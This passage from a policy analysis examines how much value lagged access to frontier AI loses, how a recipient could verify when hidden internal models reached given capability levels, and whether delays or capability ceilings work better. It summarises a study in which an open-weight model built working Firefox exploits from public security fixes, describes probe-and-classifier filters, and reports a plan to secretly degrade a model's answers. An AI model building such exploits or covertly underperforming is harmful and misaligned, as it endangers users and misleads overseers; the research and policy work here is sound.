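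Even in absolute uses, an old model loses a little value. As Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a model has no information about events after its training ended, so on its own it can't apply an amended regulation or quote a current price. A search tool largely solves this, and a guarantee could require the supplier to include one. The recipient also misses improvements, such as a tutor that is better at working out why a child is confused, though under a fixed lag it gets them some months later.

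Customers' choices fit this division. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. They scored the models on Artificial Analysis's index. The models customers chose had an average score of 51 for programming and 32 for translation. For comparison, the best model available in late 2025 scored more than 70, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 24. Translation customers were therefore using models not much better than one almost three years old. They may have chosen weaker models partly because those were cheaper, and a health ministry might choose differently from OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly young software companies.

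### A formula for the loss

Adding the two kinds of use together gives a simple formula:

value at lag L = A + C × 2^(−L / h)

L is the lag in months. A is the lasting value, which comes from absolute uses. C is the competitive value the recipient would have with no lag, and h is its half-life in months of lag. If A and C add up to 100, the result is a percentage of the newest model's value.

One imaginary recipient wants AI mainly for schools, clinics and translating public documents, so A is 80 and C is 20. Another has a large financial sector, exports software and faces frequent cyberattacks, so A is 30 and C is 70. These numbers and the two half-lives in the table are all assumptions.

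| Lag | Schools and clinics, h = 6 | Schools and clinics, h = 3 | Finance and software, h = 6 | Finance and software, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 months | 94 | 90 | 79 | 65 |
| 6 months | 90 | 85 | 65 | 48 |
| 12 months | 85 | 81 | 48 | 34 |

With a one-year lag, the schools-and-clinics recipient loses between 15 and 19 percent of the value, and the finance-and-software recipient loses between half and two thirds. Value falls fastest in the first months. With a six-month half-life, cutting the finance-and-software recipient's lag from twelve months to eleven restores about two percentage points of the value, while cutting it from one month to zero restores almost eight.

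Nobody has measured h. If competitive value rose in proportion to the length of task a model can do, METR's doubling time would put h at about 3.6 months, but there's no evidence that value rises this way.

The formula also assumes that the recipient's rivals have the frontier model. If they are six months behind too, the recipient is at no disadvantage to them. And it assumes that the value of access declines smoothly, but some contests depend on whether a model can do a particular task at all.

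### Could a two-month lag compound?

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that even a short lag could do lasting damage. A few American firms had a two-month head start with Mythos Preview, and Leicht expects the delays for later models to be at least as long. So far, firms and agencies have reportedly used the advantage mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. But future models could help these users make the easiest discoveries in a field first, or run their factories better than their competitors do. Leicht thinks the effects of a "permanent two-month lag could quickly compound". Countries without frontier AI would keep getting richer by today's standards, but they would have less and less to offer the leading economies, and so little bargaining power.

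This only works if frontier models keep a real advantage over models a few months older. Leicht gives two reasons to expect that. First, the companies following the leaders are falling behind in money and chips, and Chinese developers seem to be giving up on open weights. Second, when AI systems compete directly, no fixed level of capability is good enough, because the level needed depends on how capable the opponent's system is.

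The prediction about followers hasn't come true yet. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the public frontier when its weights were released. The point about direct competition is stronger, but it applies only to competitive uses and doesn't explain why the damage would compound.

Suppose one economy follows the same path as another, two months behind. If the leader grows by 3 percent a year, the follower is about half a percent poorer. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) assumes that a fully automated economy would grow by 18 percent a year. At that rate, the follower would be about 3 percent poorer. The percentage gap widens while growth is speeding up, but it keeps widening after that only if the leader's early gains help it pull further ahead.

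Customer loyalty could have that effect. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's users, that people who adopt a model when it first makes some job possible tend to stay with it. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active five months later, a much larger share than among people who started later. If buyers of AI-built products behave the same way, an exporter that gets a model two months late may find that a foreign competitor has already signed up its customers. That seems plausible for software, but the study covers users of models, not the customers of firms that build on them.

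### When adoption is the bottleneck

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, argues in an essay that the main delay for poor countries comes after they get access. The newest chatbots already reach them quickly, but the author expects AI to raise production there about ten years later than in the leading economies. Poor countries have less of the desk work that AI automates first, less money for machines, and less reliable electricity and internet. Their lower wages also make automation less worthwhile. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year leaves an employer $15,000 better off in Seattle but $48,000 worse off in Lilongwe, Malawi.

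The size of the lag comes from a second formula:

adoption lag = (time for machine costs to halve) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how much higher the country's ratio of machine costs to wages is. If machine costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of about ten years. In the essay's central scenario, average incomes in developing countries end up at about a fifth of what they would be without the lag. Waiting six months for the model would add at most half a year to the ten-year lag, and might add nothing if the country spent the time building power lines it needed anyway.

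Data on AI use support the view that access isn't enough. Coefficient Giving cites an IMF paper that used data on AI activity on Windows devices and found that poor countries lag in using language models. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT almost 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. Differences in which models were available to people probably explain little of a gap that large.

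A country that develops the best models doesn't necessarily use AI heavily either. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 70 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 63 percent in Singapore had used a generative AI product. The United States ranked 21st at 31 percent, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). These figures are based mostly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products, and they don't distinguish between someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe and someone who automated an accounts department.

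The ten-year figure probably overstates the adoption lag for an access guarantee, though, because it is largely about robots and other machines, and a guarantee covers software that a ministry can start using without buying them. Coefficient Giving accepts that money is a smaller obstacle for desk work, and that its argument matters much less if AI never automates physical work.

The adoption lag is also much shorter for richer countries. With the same three-year halving time, a country with a cost disadvantage of only 10 percent has a lag of about five months. A six-month wait for the model could be longer than that. A shorter access lag would therefore do more for South Korea's economy than for Malawi's.

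Even firms in rich countries need some time and money to adopt AI. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot. The bank first has to adapt a model to its own data and arrange the computing power, which may not be worthwhile if few customers will use the chatbot. If this work takes a year, the bank loses little from a three-month lag at the start, but the lag may matter more once the system is running and the bank can easily swap in a better model.

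### Six versions of Firefox

A country that adopts AI slowly is still exposed to attackers who adopt it faster. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this risk with the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

The study, for Epoch AI, is about the *patch gap*, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users' computers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix before Mozilla ships it. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can target people who don't have the update yet. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack.

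The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions, the flaw in the published fix wasn't enough to get past Firefox's other protections, so the model combined it with a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it.

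The $1,000 doesn't fully reflect how hard these attacks were to set up. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. They spent about as much again on Google Chrome without a successful attack. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders.

GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, but it was still useful to an attacker because it only had to defeat the browser that people were using that week. If defenders' guaranteed model is further behind than the best open-weight one, any criminal can download something better. Defenders' lag behind attackers therefore matters more than their lag behind the frontier. AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months is roughly the time defenders with frontier access have to prepare.

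Early access can be very valuable. Partners who got Mythos Preview early found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it gained access to the model, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to Anthropic.

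Opus 4.6 came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the difference in results is due to the models, Mozilla would have lost most of its ability to find flaws with a two-month lag, and the half-life for this kind of work would be far shorter than six months. But people may have found some of the 423 bugs, and the two projects probably involved different amounts of effort. In a fairer comparison, where the models had the same task, Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and Anthropic found that its public models built fewer even with their safeguards off.

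A newer model doesn't remove every weakness. Mozilla used Mythos Preview in April, but GLM-5.3 still broke into Firefox in the autumn. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and release them faster. A foreign ministry that uses Firefox couldn't close the gap between a fix becoming public and reaching users, however good its own model was.

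### Where customers go when a new model appears

Most other evidence on older models comes from what customers buy, and customers on OpenRouter change models quickly. The ten leading models of December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage that month. Demirer and colleagues found that the same ten had only about 30 percent three months earlier, in September, and that none of them existed in February.

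Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers switched to it from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and demand for the new model settled within a few weeks. Use of other companies' models did not noticeably fall. Use of two new Google models also grew quickly, apparently without drawing customers from other models.

This doesn't mean that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less useful. Developers usually sell a new version for about the same price as the old one, so customers can upgrade without paying much more. Still, MIT FutureTech notes that older models often keep users even though switching on OpenRouter is easy, perhaps because testing a replacement takes work.

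Much of OpenRouter's growth in 2026 went to cheaper models. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62 percent of its tokens in January and 23 percent in July. Their volume nearly tripled in that time, but the volume of other models grew much faster. Customers evidently didn't need a model from one of the leading companies for most of this work.

Even with a minority of the tokens, the four companies would have received more than half the spending if their average token cost 3.4 times as much as everyone else's. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a list price of $50 per million output tokens, and GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. So models at or near the frontier may have received most of the money even if most of the tokens went to models some months behind.

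Scientists also seem to be abandoning models sooner than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) defines a model's lifespan as the time its usage stays at or above half its peak. This is a different measure from h, though the two look similar. Researchers may drop a model because a better one is free, even though a recipient stuck with the old model would still get good work from it.

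### Paying for the newest model

Prices roughly show what customers will pay to avoid a lag. Demirer and colleagues found that prices were about 3.9 percent higher for each extra point on Artificial Analysis's index, which compounds to almost 50 percent for a ten-point advantage. The price gap can be much larger at the frontier. By Taboga's figures, running the same set of tests cost $5,631 with Fable 5 and $712 with GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be about six months behind the frontier.

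Some customers therefore paid about eight times as much for a model that was months ahead. But the premium also bought reliability, technical support and an enforceable contract, so it can't be converted directly into a half-life.

The price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving every 2.4 months. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* gives a slower fall of around 90 percent in 16 months, or a halving every 4.8 months.

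A translation is just as useful when it costs less, so neither figure is an estimate of h. But falling prices reduce the value of a promise of access. At the faster rate, a recipient promised $1 million worth of access to a fixed model could buy equivalent access for about $1,000 two years later. If a guarantee covers one model and is never updated, it soon gives the recipient almost nothing it couldn't buy cheaply elsewhere.

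### Estimates by type of use

For translation, a one-year lag probably matters very little, and the purchasing data support this directly. Tutoring is probably similar, though there is less evidence. The effect on routine diagnosis is less certain. Aubakirova and colleagues found that health was one of the fields where customers paid more per token, presumably because mistakes have serious consequences. A clinic might reasonably want a newer model even though it isn't trying to outdo a competitor.

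Programming is nearer the competitive end, since programmers buy better models than most customers do and move to new ones within weeks. A half-life of three to six months seems a reasonable guess for a software exporter, but nobody appears to have measured the sales that firms lose by using an older model. A single half-life probably doesn't fit cyber defence, because each month of early access gives defenders time to fix flaws, and much of the advantage disappears once attackers can download a similar model.

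There seems to be no public measurement of how fast access to an older model loses value in trading, where a firm that knew the answer would have good reason to keep it secret. In AI research, the companies that build the models have the best evidence. A recipient may need that evidence less, because it has already agreed to give up frontier development.

Existing data can't settle these questions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions in use side by side, but measuring how long customers resist replacement would require following them over time. *Wasted large language models* (2026) also calls for data on when a model's usage declines. No published study appears to compare the productivity of similar workers using successive generations of models.

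Such a study wouldn't be hard to design. A supplier and a recipient could give similar teams either the current model or a version three, six or twelve months old, then compare their work. For competitive uses, the teams would have to work against each other. For example, one team could attack a test network while another defended it with an older model.

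## How can a guarantee track a frontier the recipient cannot see?

How much a recipient loses from a six-month lag depends on when the six months start. If they start when a developer's staff begin using a new model, the recipient can't see the date, and the supplier benefits from reporting a later one. If they start on the day of public release, everyone can see the date, but the supplier can postpone the release, perhaps forever.

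The supplier's own government may not know the date either. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that governments can't reliably tell which models a developer uses internally or how capable they are. A state could therefore break its promise without realising it.

Negotiators could set the starting date in at least five ways. They could require developers to disclose internal models, send in a trusted evaluator, count from the public frontier with an allowance for hidden models, infer new models from training compute, or start the count when the supplier's own staff or officials begin using a model.

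### Mandatory disclosure

Under a disclosure rule, a developer files a notice whenever it has an internal model above an agreed level, and the recipient sees a list of levels and dates. Some laws already require developers to report on internal use for safety reasons, but a recipient would learn very little from these reports.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with revenues above $500 million must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer specifies another "reasonable schedule". Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, which the law defines as giving it to a third party. That report includes the release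 date but not the date staff started using the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9449* (2026), requires nearly the same summaries, but the state has to agree to any change of schedule. The state can also pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's sharing provision mentions only incident reports and employees' complaints. At least every two years, large developers must file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but none of its models. The state office can consider further reporting requirements, so New York could perhaps create a register of internal models without passing another law, though a foreign recipient would have no right to read it.

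The European Union's position is less clear. The AI Act's *Recital 97* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the law would apply to internal models. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, argues that the main exception covers only models developed and used solely for scientific research. A developer would presumably describe much of its internal AI work that way.

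Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. But Kwon and Casper found that when a model stays internal, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety process. Detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of capabilities, are due only when the company puts a model on the market.

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that run through these laws and a proposed American federal one:

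- The scope is unclear. California and New York both require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
- The rules suit products that change occasionally. A developer could assess a model in January and adjust it every day in February without reporting anything, because the developer decides which changes are significant.
- Regulators depend on what companies tell them. The federal bill would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know that there was something to request.

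A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), comes closer to what a recipient needs. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, using figures that an auditor could check, and would report material changes within four business days. A treaty could adopt that deadline and also require developers to report the date of first internal use. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration of frontier models as basic legal infrastructure that governments need whatever rules they later adopt, so a register would be useful even to a supplier with no treaty obligations.

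A supplier can cheat under this design by filing late, understating a model's ability, or calling a large improvement a minor update. The developer's employees are the people most likely to expose this, but current law gives them little protection. SB 53 protects staff who handle critical safety risks when they report a danger or a breach of the act to American authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who told a foreign ministry that a model had existed for four months before it was filed would not be protected. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's act.

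### A trusted evaluator

An evaluator could test an internal model in confidence and publish only a line such as "level 165 reached on 3 March". The recipient would get a date from someone other than the supplier, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal how the model works or even its name.

Proposals for this kind of access already exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, and its summary includes internal use in what they should examine. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly also argue that limits on development and deployment can be verified, reported and independently audited.

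In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting evaluators in this way. The paper recommends starting with three subjects: how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Capability dates aren't on that list, but someone with an employee's access could probably find them in the usage logs.

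How a developer could cheat depends on what the evaluator can see. If the evaluator tests only what the developer submits, the developer can submit an older model and withhold its best one. This is much harder when the evaluator can see which models staff are running and where the computing power goes. To hide a better model, the developer would then need a separate system that the evaluator didn't know about, and one unexplained block of chips or one careless message could reveal it.

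Even if the developer is honest, a slow evaluator could delay the date from which the lag is counted. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises this problem with OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Developers could release a model once the testing deadline had passed, so the requirement would bind them only as far as CAISI had the capacity to do the tests. The simplest remedy for a lag guarantee is to count from the day the developer began using the model, however long testing takes.

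The tests can also become outdated. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If two models get nearly everything right on a test, the evaluator can't tell that the newer one is better, and the recipient's six-month period won't start.

It also matters who employs the evaluator. CAISI is part of the supplier's government, while Britain's AISI lost its early access to Anthropic's models for several weeks in 2026. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes an international network of safety institutes that would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A lag guarantee needs much less, perhaps a small, jointly appointed team allowed to publish only scores and dates. To prevent leaks, the supplier would probably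 insist that the recipient's appointees work on the supplier's premises.

### The public frontier, with an allowance

Counting from public releases avoids the need to see inside a developer at all. The parties agree how long models usually stay hidden and subtract that allowance from the lag:

delivery date = public release date + agreed lag − allowance

With a six-month lag and a three-month allowance, the recipient gets each capability level three months after the public does. Three months is within the one-to-four-month range estimated earlier for general capability. The recipient's true lag is four months if the developer releases a model after one month of internal use, and eight months if the developer waits five.

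Arms control offers a precedent for limiting an agreement to what outsiders can see. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed by a single number, the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The two sides never resolved the dispute. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and both countries continued them.

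Likewise, a supplier under this design can keep using models it doesn't release. It can do this without lying, so there is no breach to expose. Competition gives some protection, because any developer's release of a model at the same level would start the count. That protection is weaker if the supplier's government controls all releases, or if the leading developers stop selling their best models, as some of their staff have discussed.

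A partial fix is to assume that the frontier keeps rising when releases stop. If no new leading model appears for four months, the agreement could treat the frontier as having risen at its recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, or about five points over that period, unless the supplier lets an evaluator confirm that it hasn't. The supplier would then have a reason to allow the evaluation, because otherwise it would have to provide access to a more capable model. But if progress had slowed, the supplier would have to prove that it had no better model, which is difficult even for an honest developer.

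### Inference from training compute

A large training run is hard to hide completely, because it occupies thousands of chips and uses a lot of electricity for weeks or months, in buildings that satellites can photograph. If the agreement already counts computing power, inspectors may have better records. They could use these to estimate how large a run was and when it ended, then start the six months from that date.

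They couldn't tell how good the resulting model was. If a developer repeats last year's run of 10^26 operations with better algorithms, the new model may be equivalent to one trained with 2.8 × 10^26 or 1.5 × 10^27 operations using last year's algorithms, depending on which of the earlier efficiency estimates is right. The run may also have failed. A supplier therefore shouldn't owe the recipient a model just because a data centre was busy.

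A developer could cheat by splitting a run between sites, disguising training as ordinary customer traffic, or improving an existing model through post-training. Post-training is the biggest problem. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without changing the base model, and an inspector watching for a huge new run would have missed it. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's compute total, but an outsider would need the developer's records to calculate that total.

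Unexplained chip purchases or electricity use could expose a hidden training run, so tracking compute is most useful for deciding when to inspect a developer. If a very large run ended three months ago and the developer has declared nothing new, an evaluator has a good reason to visit.

### First use by the supplier

The last approach is to start the six months when the supplier's government or the developer's staff begin using the model for real work. From that day the supplier has an advantage over the recipient. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so a six-month lag would have required the supplier to deliver that level of capability by 24 August, regardless of the public release.

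The first use of a model leaves more evidence than storing its weights on a server. Staff have accounts, computers keep logs, and people in other departments notice that their colleagues have a better tool. The supplier can leave less evidence by letting only a few researchers use the model, but it then gives up much of the benefit.

Government use is harder to observe. American officials can now see some models up to 30 days before release, so there should be official records of the dates they got access. But the rules for this access are unpublished, and a recipient would probably need a treaty right even to learn the date.

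The obvious way for a supplier to cheat is to describe work as testing. Kwon and Casper note that an internal model may move from experiment to daily use gradually, with no moment that clearly counts as deployment. A numerical trigger would leave less to argue about. For example, the count could start once 50 employees have used a model for a week, or once it has taken up 1 percent of the developer's internal computing for a week. A supplier might stop at 49 employees, but that is a much smaller evasion than using the model across the whole company while calling it testing.

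However, a first-use rule only determines which date matters, and the recipient would still rely on disclosure or an evaluator to learn that date.

### What counts as a model?

All these designs except the public index need a rule for when an internal system counts as new. During training, developers save many copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, and later ones are usually better. The difference can be large even between versions with the same name. thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a report in which AISI found a substantial gap in ability between an early version of Mythos Preview and a later one. The later version gets no date of its own if it counts as the same model, but if every checkpoint counts as new, the developer could be filing notices every day.

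Kwon and Casper describe how an assessed internal model can also split into several versions, each adapted to a different job and changing separately. A released product has to stay fairly stable because customers build on it, but an internal model doesn't.

Dating levels of capability would be easier than dating individual models. The parties could set a mark at every two points on a scale like the ECI and record when any version in internal use first reached each one. At 14 points a year, models would reach a new mark roughly every seven weeks. Six months after each date, the recipient would be entitled to a model at that level. The supplier could choose which one, so it wouldn't have to hand over an experimental system that ignores security rules. A model that the developer never meant to release would still count when setting the date.

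Specialised models need more than one scale, since a model far ahead only in mathematics would barely raise a general index. The parties could set separate marks for two or three fields, such as software and cyber defence, though this would require more testing. Evaluators would also have to run each model with the tools and reasoning time that staff give it. The EU code already treats extra tools and more computing power per answer as possible reasons to update a model's report.

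The guarantee could exempt brief experiments, say up to 14 days of use on the privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues list, such as AI research. A developer could then stay under the limit indefinitely by switching to a slightly different version every 13 days. Adding up the days for all versions from the same original training run would prevent this.

### A model hidden for four months

Suppose a supplier finishes training a model on 1 December and its staff start using the model on 1 January. The guaranteed lag is six months, so the recipient should have a model at the same level by 1 July. The supplier conceals the model for four months, then announces and releases it on 1 May.

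The table shows how many months after 1 January the recipient gets that capability. "Exposed" means the evidence comes out before 1 July and the supplier then delivers on the corrected date.

| Design | True lag if hiding works | True lag if exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | 10 months | 6 months, if filings must give the date of first use |
| Trusted evaluator | 10 months | 6 months if the count starts at first use, up to 9 if it starts when a quarterly check finds the model |
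| Public frontier with a three-month allowance | 7 months | 7 months |
| Training compute | 10 months | 5 months, counting from the end of the run |
| First use | 10 months | 6 months |

The public index gives the best result when nobody discovers the model, and its result is the same whether or not the model is discovered. It does much worse if the supplier takes longer to release the model. A release a year after first use would produce a true lag of 15 months, and if the supplier never released the model, the recipient would wait until another developer publicly matched it.

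The other designs all depend on exposure, which makes it attractive to combine them. The count would start at first use, an evaluator with access to the logs would establish that date, and the public index would set a latest delivery date in case the evaluator missed something. In this example, the recipient would get the model after six months if the evaluator identified the date correctly and after seven if it didn't.

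### Making concealment unprofitable

Whether a supplier hides a model will depend partly on what it stands to lose. Let G be the value to the supplier of the four extra months, p the chance of exposure, and F the penalty. If the supplier keeps what it gained even when caught, hiding doesn't pay when

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G / p

There seems to be no published estimate of G. If it were $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed these amounts:

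| Chance of exposure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | $10 billion |
| 25 percent | $4 billion |
| 50 percent | $2 billion |
| 90 percent | $1.1 billion |

Existing fines are far below this. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if exposure were certain, a $3 million fine would deter only concealment worth less than $3 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims, and that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One reason to do so is that, under the formula, raising the chance of exposure from 10 to 50 percent cuts the necessary penalty by four fifths.

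A recipient may also have trouble collecting billions of dollars from a foreign government. The supplier could deposit the money with a third party in advance, or the penalty could be earlier access to later models. For each month of concealment, the supplier would deliver a later model k months early. If a month is worth the same on every model, this deters concealment when k is greater than 1/p, where p is the chance of exposure. With a 25 percent chance of exposure, the penalty for four months of concealment would have to exceed 16 months. But if the lag is six months, no model can arrive more than six months early, so the penalty would have to be spread over at least three later models. If it applied to only one, the chance of exposure would have to exceed two thirds.

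That may be achievable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that an employee or a leaked document reveals the model. The chance over four months is then 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 percent. An evaluator with an independent 50 percent chance of finding the model would raise the total to 67 percent, just enough for the one-model penalty to work. These figures are illustrative, and the real chances wouldn't be fully independent, since a developer careful enough to fool an evaluator would probably keep its staff quiet too. However, evidence can also surface after the four months. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and a treaty could require the same for usage logs.

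A fixed penalty is also weak because G varies from model to model. A supplier gains little by hiding a routine update but could gain a lot by hiding a jump like Mythos Preview, so it would be most tempted to cheat on the models the recipient most needs. The penalty should therefore grow with the hidden model's lead in points.

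## Should suppliers withhold by time or by capability?

With a six-month lag counted from first use, a recipient would have been entitled to all of Mythos Preview's capabilities in August 2026, including its hacking skills. A supplier might be willing to share such a model's programming and mathematics skills much sooner, and its hacking skills much later or never, but a rule based only on dates doesn't allow for this.

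The alternative to a delay is a *capability ceiling*, a limit on what a supplied model may be able to do, whatever its age. Suppliers can release abilities below the ceiling immediately but must withhold those above it until someone raises it, whereas a delay makes every ability available eventually.

### Steady progress and sudden jumps

Let F(t) be the frontier's capability in some field at time t, and R(t) the recipient's. With a delay of L months or a ceiling at level K, the two rules are:

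delay: R(t) = F(t − L)

ceiling: R(t) = the lower of F(t) and K

Suppose the frontier is at 160 points and rises by 14 points a year. One recipient gets models after a six-month delay, and another gets only models that score 165 or below.

| Months from the start | Frontier | Six-month delay | Ceiling at 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 160 |
| 6 | 167 | 160 | 165 |
| 12 | 174 | 167 | 165 |
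| 24 | 188 | 181 | 165 |

A recipient whose access is delayed always stays seven points behind the frontier. A recipient under a capability ceiling keeps up with the frontier for about four months and then stops improving. The ceiling gives its recipient more capable AI than the delay does for the first ten months, but after two years it leaves that recipient 23 points behind the frontier.

Suppose the frontier stays at 160 points for a year and then jumps to 170 in a day. The delayed recipient is level with the frontier before the jump, ten points behind for the next six months, and then level again. The recipient with the ceiling gets half of the improvement immediately and stays five points behind indefinitely. If a dangerous ability first appears at 168 points, the delayed recipient gets it after six months, whether or not anyone has found a defence, while the recipient with the ceiling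 does not get it.

### Does waiting make an ability safer?

Delaying access to a model protects against misuse only if somebody uses the time to strengthen defenses, as people do in cybersecurity. The first partners to get Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities, and once users have installed the fix for a flaw, an attacker who gets the model later can't use that flaw against them.

Biology is different because defences take much longer to build, so a model that can help design a pathogen is nearly as dangerous six months later. A ceiling on capability therefore suits this risk much better than a delay. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons, although it fell short of the company's threshold for replacing world-class specialists.

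But the same ability can be valuable to a recipient. In one of Anthropic's tests, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered strain of rice blast, a crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Six teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a rice-growing country would want a model that can help with such work, and a ceiling on advanced biology might deny it one.

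A ministry facing a delay knows when the next improvement will arrive, though not what it will be, whereas a ceiling tells it which capabilities it can't have but leaves it unsure for how long. Anthropic tightened and then loosened Fable 5's ceilings within two months of the model's release. When the model returned on 1 July after the American government's June directive, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique behind the dispute in more than 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). By 7 August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still barred virology and toxicology, so a foreign hospital planning a virology project would not have known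 when the restriction would end.

### Which rule is easier to check?

To check a delay, the recipient has to know when the frontier reached a given level, which may depend on a model it can't see. A ceiling partly avoids this problem. If a treaty entitles the recipient to everything up to 165 points, the recipient can test whether its own model reaches 165. It needs to know about the supplier's best model only while the frontier is below 165.

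With a capability ceiling, a recipient may not be able to tell a deliberate limit from a bad answer. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling the user, by altering prompts and steering the model internally. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong protests, and Fable 5 now visibly hands such requests to a weaker model.

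Even visible limits can cause confusion. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says that many users thought Fable 5 was less intelligent when it returned in July. Outside testers needed a day to show that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A recipient could run the same kind of test every week, using a fixed set of harmless tasks and counting how many the supplier's filters blocked. This would work well if the agreement required a notice with every blocked request, but badly if the supplier could secretly weaken answers.

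### How to build a ceiling

The quickest method is to put filters around a finished model, which is how Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5. For cybersecurity, Anthropic filters in two stages. A detector called a *probe* monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags suspicious exchanges. A second AI model then examines those exchanges, and Anthropic's system uses both results to determine whether to block them. Users of Anthropic's apps get a notice whenever a request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Programmers using the API get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

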